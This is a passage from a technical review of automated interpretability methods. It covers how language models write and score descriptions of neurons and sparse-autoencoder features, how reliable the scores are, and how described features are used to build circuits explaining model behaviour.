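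*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, reports the cost of describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. The explainer read about 51 billion tokens, or roughly 110,000 per neuron, because it made 25 attempts at every description. Writing the descriptions cost about $16,000 and scoring them about $5,200, or 4.6 cents per neuron in total. SAE features have only positive activations, so each needs one description instead of two, and a million of them would cost about $23,000 at the same rate.

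### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

Each error needs different evidence. An explainer that sees only texts on which the feature is active has no way to notice that "bus stop" doesn't activate it. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by giving their explainer 49 texts per feature:

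- 10 from the highest band of activation
- 24 from lower bands, two from each
- 5 chosen at random
- 10 that contained the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts

The last group helps to correct descriptions that are too broad, and the lower bands help with those that are too narrow.

The explainer and the prompt also affect how broad a description is. Neuronpedia displays three automatic descriptions for one feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "scientific texts". GPT-5 wrote that the feature responds to specialised jargon, especially from molecular biology. According to o4-mini, it responds specifically to mentions of a protein complex called PRC2 and the chemical change it makes to DNA's packaging. All three could fit the same strongest examples. Choosing between them would require testing the feature on other texts, such as a physics paper and a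 biology paper that doesn't mention PRC2.

A feature from layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows how extra evidence can change a description. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) began with the 45 examples that Neuronpedia stored for it. Most of the activations were on the English word "the", so an explainer could reasonably have described the feature as active on that word.

The researchers then ran a vocabulary scan. They gave the model each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in its vocabulary separately, after the marker that starts a text, and recorded the feature's activation. It was active on 22 of them, including these:

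| Token | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| InThe | 40.25 | "in the", as written in computer code |
| inthe | 29.00 | the same |
| Nei | 21.75 | Italian for "in the" (plural) |
| Nella | 17.75 | Italian for "in the" (feminine) |
| Nel | 15.25 | Italian for "in the" (masculine) |

The others included related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. None of the 22 tokens appeared in the 45 stored examples, so the first description was too narrow. It was also too broad, because "the" doesn't activate the feature by itself. "The" was in the stored examples, so it can't have been one of the 22. It probably needs a word such as "in" before it. The evidence supports a description such as "phrases meaning 'in the', in several languages".

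The automatic system that Liu and colleagues were testing instead described the feature as responding to Italian words such as "nel", "nella", "nei" and "nelle". This description got a perfect score, although it leaves out "InThe", the token that activated the feature most strongly in the scan. The system had tested the description on texts that should activate the feature if the description was right, and on similar texts that should not. A description that is too narrow can pass both tests if the second group includes none of the cases it misses.

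### Explainers trained for the task

Explainers often produce very different descriptions from the same evidence. Choi and colleagues show five attempts at describing one neuron in Llama's last layer. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a second model predicted from the description. The best description, with a score of 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Two of the others were the capital letters A and B (0.28) and mentions of stability or reliability (0.08).

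Choi and colleagues used this variation to train a better explainer:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, treating positive and negative activations separately.
2. The second model scored them, and the researchers kept the best one in each case.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to go straight from the marked texts to the best description.

The fine-tuned explainer reached a score in 50 attempts that would take the original about 150. The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the fine-tuned explainer's best descriptions, and it did slightly better than that explainer.

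They also found that small changes to the prompt mattered. Marking the active words worked better than OpenAI's earlier format, which gave a number from 0 to 10 after every token. One solved example worked better than several. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, possibly because it made the attempts less varied. This last result comes from a 2024 model and may not hold for newer ones.

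Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of 32, then rose again. This roughly matches the experience of people who label features by hand, although OpenAI's researchers had suspected that the later layers were the hardest.

The fine-tuned explainer also did better than a person. One of the researchers described 100 neurons from the same strongest texts and could test drafts with the scoring model. On new texts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Because the scoring model was trained on automatic descriptions and might have favoured them, the researchers repeated the comparison with a general model, Llama 3.1 70B. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, with 0.38 compared to 0.34.

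This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who trusted human labels more, but the conditions differed. Choi and colleagues' annotator spent under four minutes on each neuron, tried about three descriptions to the explainer's 25, and saw only the texts that activated the neuron most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues could also see which tokens a feature promoted and which other features it was connected to. So the explainer did better than a person working quickly from the same limited evidence, but Choi and colleagues did not compare it with an expert who investigated a neuron thoroughly.

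An explainer trained on the highest-scoring descriptions also picks up any faults in the scoring. Choi and colleagues warn that their scoring model could learn to give high scores to wording that helps it predict activations but means little to a person. Their scores also came mostly from the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Neurons that matter for a particular answer often have activations below that range, where the description may not apply. For example, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content.

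### Descriptions of what a feature does to the output

All the methods so far describe what activates a feature, which can leave its role unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The same texts would activate it in both cases.

There are two common ways to find out what a feature does to the output. The cheaper one, vocabulary projection, needs only the model's weights:

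effect on token *v* = **d** · **u**ᵥ

Here **d** is again the feature's decoder vector, and **u**ᵥ is the vector the model uses to compute the score of token *v* after the last layer. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest results. This calculation leaves out how the layers in between process the feature. Liu and colleagues found that in early layers these top tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, so they add little new information. In late layers, where less processing remains, they are closer to the feature's real effect.

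The second way is to amplify the feature while the model runs and record which tokens become more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) used this evidence in a method called Token Change, and also combined output evidence with the usual activating texts. Liu and colleagues cite their finding that the combined descriptions were more faithful than those based on either kind of evidence alone. Token Change also needs little computation, using about 4,800 tokens of language-model processing per feature in Liu and colleagues' tests.

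Those tests also suggest that what activates a feature and what it promotes are often different. Liu and colleagues took 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which they had good descriptions of both, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Same meaning (about 29%).** One feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- **Different but related (64%).** One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
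- **No clear relation (about 7%).** One feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The percentages are approximate, because sorting features into groups takes judgement. Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 40 features into the groups and agreed on only 70% of them. Still, a reader could not learn from a label such as "tourism" that amplifying the feature makes the model name particular places. Anyone who wants to use a feature to change the model's behaviour needs to know this.

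### Several descriptions for one unit

A single phrase cannot describe a polysemantic unit well. An explainer given texts about two unrelated subjects may describe only the more common one, or produce a phrase vague enough to cover both, such as "technical terms".

The simplest remedy is to split the unit's activations and describe each part separately. Choi and colleagues did this with positive and negative activations, which are often related but not the same. One neuron was strongly positive on mentions of the east, such as "east coast" and "eastern", and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. A single set of examples ranked by positive activation would have shown only the mentions of the east.

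PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues, gives a unit several descriptions when one is not enough. According to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf, the PRISM team also measured how similar a unit's descriptions were, since a unit whose descriptions are all alike may have only one meaning. To test the method, they had people label polysemantic neurons with more than one concept. Feldhus and Kopf also cite evidence that a unit can represent different concepts at different activation strengths, in which case the texts should be split by strength.

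It isn't always clear how to divide the texts. Splitting them by subject would give the "John" neuron two accurate descriptions, one for software and one for the Gospels, but hide that it promotes the same token in both. Grouping activations by their connections, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids this but takes more work.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

The basic procedure gives the explainer one fixed set of texts. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can instead propose a description, write texts to test it, and revise it when the results don't fit. The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) cover an early example, MAIA, which proposes inputs and tests them. SAGE (2026) revises descriptions of SAE features in a similar way.

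In September 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), which works on both ends of a feature. For each one, it writes three texts: what activates the feature, what it promotes when amplified, and how the two are connected. The agent has up to 10 rounds to improve them. In each round it:

1. tests the first description on new texts that should activate the feature and on similar ones that should not
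2. amplifies the feature in texts that activate it, and checks whether the second description covers the promoted tokens without covering suppressed ones
3. asks a judge model to rate the connection between the two, from 1 to 5
4. finds the part that failed, decides what new evidence or wording it needs, and repeats only the steps that this affects

The agent can also change how it looks for evidence. For another feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a vocabulary scan found no tokens that activated the feature. The agent repeated the scan with "Despite" in front of each token, and 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to words for good qualities when they follow "despite".

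The researchers compared DAFI with SAGE, Token Change and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code ran on the same model as DAFI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had the same limit of 10 rounds. It had ready-made scripts for each step and a tool for reading the scores, but no instructions for fixing particular failures.

| Method | Features | Activation description | Output description | Connection (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
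|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no budget | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

DAFI's lead over SAGE and Token Change is hard to interpret because DAFI, unlike them, revised its descriptions using the scores by which the researchers then compared the methods. Claude Code also had this advantage, so it is a fairer comparison, though it was tested on only 25 features. Without a budget, Claude Code met all the pass marks on 19 of them (76%). In a larger test, DAFI met them all on 200 of 250 features (80%). DAFI had a similar success rate and used about one-eighteenth as many tokens.

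On the same 250 features, 8% of DAFI's first attempts met all the pass marks, compared with 80% after revision. Some of the improvement may come from repeating noisy tests until the result is good enough. The final success rate also depends heavily on the pass marks. It drops to 50% if the activation tests require 90% accuracy instead of 80%, and to 16% if the connection has to score 5 instead of 4.

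The same model wrote the descriptions and judged them, so Liu and colleagues compared its judgements with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on whether a description passed in 87% of cases for outputs and 80% for connections. The two researchers, who could not see the scores, agreed with the judge about the connection on 95% and 92.5% of a sample of 40 features. This is good evidence that the connections look plausible to people who know the field. But a plausible connection can still be wrong, and people easily imagine connections between two lists of words.

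DAFI also saves notes on revisions that worked. After it had described 120 features, its success rate on 50 others was 92%, up from 58%, and it needed an average of 2.4 rounds instead of 4. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 features. The notes also helped on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, but all three scores stayed lower there than on Gemma.

Agents still use too many tokens to be practical for describing whole dictionaries. At 0.76 million tokens per feature, the 16,384 features of one small SAE would take about 12 billion tokens, and a dictionary of a million features would take 760 billion. Scanning the vocabulary instead of a large text collection saves processing only when there are few features. For one feature, the model under study had to read 87% less text. For 100 features, it had to read 86% more than in a single pass over the collection, because the agent's follow-up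 scans added up, while one pass serves every feature. The basic procedure is therefore more practical for labelling a whole dictionary, and agents are better for the few features that matter in a particular explanation.

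## How to score a description

In most tests of a description, a second language model, the judge, uses the description to predict something about the feature, and the score measures the prediction's accuracy. The four main tests differ in what the judge predicts: the feature's activation on each token (simulation), which texts activate it (detection), which words within a text activate it (fuzzing), or how the output changes when someone amplifies the feature (intervention scoring).

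### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score its descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. It has three steps:

1. Take texts for which the real activations are on record.
2. Give the judge the description and ask it to predict the activation on every token, from 0 to 10.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens together.

The formula for the correlation is

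r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where *a* is a real activation, *p* is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the correlation is 0.97. The judge missed the weaker activation, but this hardly affected the score. A description scores well in simulation mainly by locating the strongest activations.

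Most units are rarely active, so a few random texts may contain no activations. OpenAI therefore also used "top-and-random" sets, in which half the texts are those that activate the neuron most strongly. EleutherAI points out that scoring on these sets also favours broad descriptions. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a judge that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation, because random texts seldom include other uses, such as "bus stop".

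Even so, OpenAI's scores were low. The average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores were much lower when the model under study was larger. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe the neurons of an old model and GPT-4 wrote the descriptions.

OpenAI also proposed a stricter version, ablation scoring, which puts the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones:

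score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) ÷ (change in output with the average activation)

A score of 1 means the model's output probabilities stay the same, and 0 means the predictions are no better than a constant. Tigges and colleagues' test of simulated neuron activations, described earlier, works on the same principle. OpenAI found that the test took too much compute for routine use and mostly relied on the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

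Even the basic version takes a lot of compute if the judge has to write out a number for every token. A version that takes less has the judge process the text once, with every activation marked as unknown. For each token, the researcher then averages the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This requires access to the judge's probabilities, which companies with closed models often do not provide.

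### Detection

In detection, the judge reads whole texts and decides which activate the feature. EleutherAI's original version used 50 texts that activated the feature (five from each tenth of its activation range) and 20 random texts that did not. The judge saw them five at a time in random order.

The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. If the judge accepts 8 of 10 activating texts and 1 of 10 others, the shares are 80% and 90%, and the balanced accuracy is 85%. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

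A description that scores 85% can still perform badly on ordinary text, where the feature is much rarer than in the test. Suppose the feature is active on 1 text in 1,000. In a million texts, the judge would flag 800 of the 1,000 that activate the feature, and 10% of the other 999,000, which is 99,900 texts. Only 800 of the 100,700 flagged texts, or 0.8%, would activate the feature.

A description can score well on detection if it gets the context right but names the wrong word in that context. The score also depends on which activating texts the researcher includes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives the example of a Gemma 2 9B feature with two automatic descriptions. The one written from the strongest examples covered only buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The one written from the whole activation range also mentioned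 "buff" and "Buffy". A test using only the strongest activations would have missed the difference, but on texts from the whole range the first description scored 0.74 and the second 0.93.

The choice of inactive texts matters just as much. Suppose a researcher describes the "stop" feature as "the word 'stop'", and the judge applies this description perfectly. With ten random texts as the inactive group, none of which contains "stop", the description scores 100%. With ten texts that mention bus stops and stop signs instead, it scores 50%. Such "hard negatives" are necessary because most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text will rarely contain the right word in the wrong context.

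### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the judge reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on tokens that activate the feature in the correct examples, and on tokens that do not in the others. The score is again balanced accuracy.

Fuzzing tests whether a description picks out the right words, so its score can differ from the detection score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature described as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further information, often in formal or descriptive writing. It was often active on "is", as in "This is needed because". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that a marked "is" fitted it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because many texts contain a linking verb and the judge could not tell from the description which of them would activate the feature.

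Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. The description of another feature, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge only had to recognise that the marked text was part of a web address for fuzzing, but had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature for simulation.

The wrongly marked examples are usually easy to reject, since software picks the marked words at random. But the judge in EleutherAI's first experiments was very bad at rejecting them, and EleutherAI suggested that the task might be too hard for it.

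### Intervention scoring

The first three tests can show that a description predicts when a feature is active, but they leave open what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a test based on steering:

1. Take texts that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it is active.
2. Let the model continue each text by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
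3. Show each continued text to the judge, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability that the judge gives to the description as the next words.
4. Average the difference between the two cases:

S = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the description has a probability of 2% after a steered text and 0.5% after a normal one, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. A score near zero means the judge gives the description about the same probability after either text.

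Strong steering makes almost any feature easy to describe, because the model may just repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. They wrote the descriptions by looking at which tokens became more likely in 10 texts, and scored them on 30 others.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones, and SAE features scored higher than random directions. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection, but amplifying it clearly made the model produce words about reputation. A low score on the first three tests may therefore mean that the description covers the text that activates the feature when it should cover the feature's effect on the model's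 output.

This test rewards descriptions of immediate, visible effects. Eight tokens are too few to show a feature's influence on a long argument. Features in early layers also scored low, perhaps because later layers do so much more processing.

### What the tests cost and how far they agree

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Prices have fallen since, so the ratios matter more than the amounts.

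| Test | What it rewards | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Locating the strongest activations | Weak activations, and rare contexts where the description is wrong | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token |
| Detection | Recognising the right kind of text | Which word activates the feature | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Recognising the right words | Which contexts activate the feature | $676 |
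| Intervention scoring | Predicting a visible effect on the output | Delayed or indirect effects | No estimate; needs new runs of the model under study |

An even cheaper test, at about $50, uses a small embedding model to turn the description and the texts into vectors, then checks whether the activating texts are closer to the description than the other texts are. It is useful for a first pass, but its scores agreed less with human ratings. When people rated 81 descriptions against at least five texts each, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding test.

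The tests also agree only partly with one another. Across 800 descriptions, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. This is to be expected, since simulation and fuzzing both concern individual words.

These scores are hard to interpret without reference points. On fuzzing, descriptions of features from a large Gemma dictionary had a median score of 0.76, while random descriptions scored 0.51 and descriptions of an untrained SAE's features scored 0.55. Descriptions written by a person scored 0.75, so a score in this range does not necessarily mean that the explainer did badly. Scores also depend on the judge. When a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged the same descriptions, the median dropped from 0.76 to 0.70.

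### What was wrong with descriptions that scored well

Soon after OpenAI released its neuron descriptions, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked the best of them. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they built two sets of sentences:

- They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The neuron should be active on all of these.
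- They searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the description. All of them should.

The neuron was active in 64% of the sentences that fitted the description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the cases where the neuron was active (recall). One neuron's description was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron was active on "1959" and not on "2003". It was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

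The researchers give an example of how such descriptions could get high simulation scores. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. A top-and-random set has five texts with the strongest activations, all containing "2000", and five random texts. If 1 text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the error has no effect on the score.

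Huang and colleagues' test is strict in that it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, so a higher threshold would probably have raised recall. But it would not have improved precision, because it can only reduce the number of sentences in which the neuron counts as active.

They then tested whether the model used these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. For example, the model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". To test a neuron described as representing years, they would record its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it while the model processed the first prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to "2001".

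No single neuron had such an effect, so they swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions in tasks about numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They compared choosing the neurons by OpenAI's descriptions and scores, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activations matched the relevant words. Choosing by descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing by activations worked much better in every task. The model's MLP layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

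Some of the descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Another description read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Different judges may settle such questions differently.

### How much scores depend on the procedure

Two studies from 2026 examined the scores themselves. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature gets a similar score when someone repeats the test with slightly different choices. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and tested between 100 and 267 features in each condition. They varied four choices one at a time:

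- the collection of texts (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of activating texts from one collection
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description, with its meaning kept the same

Their main measure was the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within each feature)

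An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the choice changes. An ICC near 0 means the scores do not reliably distinguish features. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
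| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the judge's scores depend on what the description means. All the scores changed a lot when the texts were changed. A new random draw from the same collection was enough to make simulation scores useless for ranking features. In both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random lists would. Fuzzing was unreliable in every row, although it had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' comparison.

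The four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. In simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The share for the type of SAE was largest in detection on Apertus-8B, at 11%, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the kinds of text. A feature that responds to legal terms could reasonably score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores also differed between the two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less likely.

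Much of the effect of the random draw is probably ordinary sampling error. In the earlier detection example, with ten texts of each kind, the score of 85% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That is large compared with the differences between features, since the middle half of features in Paulo and colleagues' data had detection scores between 63% and 85%. With 100 texts of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

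Averages over many features vary less than the scores of individual features. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections. The study is therefore stronger evidence against choosing individual features by their scores than against comparing whole dictionaries. But differences between dictionaries are often just as small. Paulo and colleagues' larger Gemma dictionary scored 0.03 higher than the smaller one on fuzzing, so comparing two dictionaries requires using the same texts and procedure for both.

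### Scores that do not require a description

A score can also be perfectly repeatable but misleading. If the correct answers can be guessed from how the test was built, they can be guessed every time, so van der Ben and colleagues' method would not detect the problem. Chen looked for such shortcuts in four public scoring pipelines, using rules that ignored both the description and the words of the text.

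The clearest case was in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small. Each test had 20 activating texts and five inactive ones. The software marked the strongly active tokens in the activating texts, but calculated the number of marks for the inactive ones differently. As a result, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive texts had 3.6. Chen's rule rejected a text if its number of marks matched the number the software gave inactive texts, and accepted it otherwise. Over 500 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

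Chen had to specify in the first rule how many marks the inactive texts had. A second rule used only the marks in each test and rejected the texts with the most. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges. On a small set of tests for Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear whether the second rule beat the judges.

Simulation had similar shortcuts:

- **Position.** Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73.
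- **Order.** OpenAI's published files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. For a sample of 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout those five texts and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227. GPT-4's simulations, using the descriptions, scored 0.160.

A test can contain a shortcut that the judge does not use. GPT-4, for example, was not shown the order of OpenAI's files, so it could not have used it. For the fuzzing tests, Chen rebuilt the items so that activating and inactive texts had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule then fell to chance, but the score of a Llama 3.1 70B judge changed by only 0.001, and the gap between two Gemma dictionaries stayed about the same. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark, which is some evidence that it relied on position.

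Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence of the description's quality, but that published rankings have not been shown to be wrong. The conclusion about rankings is based on limited tests, including one comparison between dictionaries and one ranking of 49 features.

Feldhus and Kopf similarly object that a high simulation score may reflect the judge's skill at finding patterns. Swapping in another feature's description is a direct way to check this. Chen ran this test on 49 features, using 64-token texts in which the strongest activation could be anywhere. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. For both models, nearly all of the score depended on the description.

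### A protocol for scoring descriptions

These results suggest the following procedure for a description that someone intends to rely on:

1. **Set aside the test texts first.** Nobody should use them to write, revise or choose a description. Take activating texts from the whole activation range, and use about 100 of them instead of 10.
2. **Include hard negatives.** Look for inactive texts that contain the feature's usual words in other contexts, and texts that activate features with similar directions. Keep a separate group of random texts, and report the two groups separately.
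3. **Remove clues to the answer.** Cut texts at random positions, so that the strongest activation is not always in the middle. For fuzzing, use the same number and pattern of marks in correct and incorrect examples. Keep the marker that the model normally sees at the start of a text: when Chen left it out, the recomputed activations barely correlated with the original ones.
4. **Fix the judge.** Use the same model, prompt and text length for every description in a comparison. Length matters because Jev's average score was 0.08 higher on 17-token texts than on 64-token ones. A judge with downloadable weights is safer, since a company may withdraw its model. Chen could not rerun Gemini 2.0 Flash for this reason.
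5. **Run two controls.** Score each feature with another feature's description, and score the best rule that uses no description. The real description should beat both.
6. **Repeat the test.** Draw new texts several times and report how much the scores change. van der Ben and colleagues recommend this as the cheapest check of reliability, and ask researchers to report the collection of texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.
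7. **Estimate precision at the natural firing rate.** If the feature is active on a share *r* of ordinary texts, and the judge accepts a share *t* of activating texts and *f* of inactive ones, then

precision = rt ÷ (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts activates a feature, and a judge using the description flags 80% of those texts. For at least half of the flagged texts to activate the feature, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of the other texts. A test with 100 random texts can't measure a rate that low, because a judge that makes no mistakes on them could still have an error rate of up to about 3%. A more practical method is to search a large collection for texts that fit the description and check how many of them activate the feature.

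8. **Test the effect separately.** Detection and fuzzing are suitable for a description of what activates the feature. A description of what it causes needs an intervention, at a fixed strength and on new texts, with shuffled descriptions as a control. The two results should stay separate, because an average would hide a feature like the "reputation" one, whose effect is clear even though its activating texts are hard to describe.

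## How to explain a behaviour from described features

To explain a behaviour, a researcher has to find out which features mattered and how they affected one another. Sparse feature circuits show this for a behaviour that occurs across many prompts, while attribution graphs show it for one output on one prompt.

### Sparse feature circuits

Many SAE features are active on any prompt, and most have little to do with the behaviour under study. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ranked features by their estimated causal effect on the behaviour. They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. For subject-verb agreement, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured

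m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in *m* on the first prompt when the feature takes the activation it has on the second. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each feature, so they estimated it from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the feature's activations on the two prompts. If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation rises from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature. The estimates were too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so the researchers averaged the gradient over 10 points between the two activations. When they had only one prompt, they estimated the effect of setting the activation to zero.

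Features with large enough effects form the circuit, along with the strongest links between them. The circuit also includes the part of each activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. On the agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while neurons needed about 1,500 for half of it. (These "neurons" were coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream, not the units inside the MLP.)

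Small circuits are easier to read but explain less of the behaviour. For sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others that detect the start of a phrase or clause modifying it, and others that promote the matching verb. They used a high cutoff to keep this circuit down to 86 nodes, and it reproduced only 21% of the behaviour.

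They also used descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained it to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit contained 67 features. They inspected the texts that activated each feature and the output tokens it affected, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

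| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features that people judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

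Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. But each description only had to show whether a feature concerned profession, which did not require precision. The researchers had also built the data around gender, so they presumably knew what to look for.

Marks and colleagues also found circuits for thousands of behaviours that software had identified by clustering similar predictions. The circuit for one cluster, which consisted of predictions of the next item in a sequence, contained both general features for succession and narrow ones that recognise patterns such as "A3 … A", although the cluster had seemed to have a single mechanism. A circuit for many prompts can therefore merge several mechanisms, so showing which one produced a particular answer requires tracing that prompt separately.

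### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trace single prompts. They begin by replacing the model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

The researchers correct the transcoder's errors on the prompt under study by adding a constant at every layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. They also freeze the attention pattern, which sets how much each attention head reads from each token, and the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to control their length. Both keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

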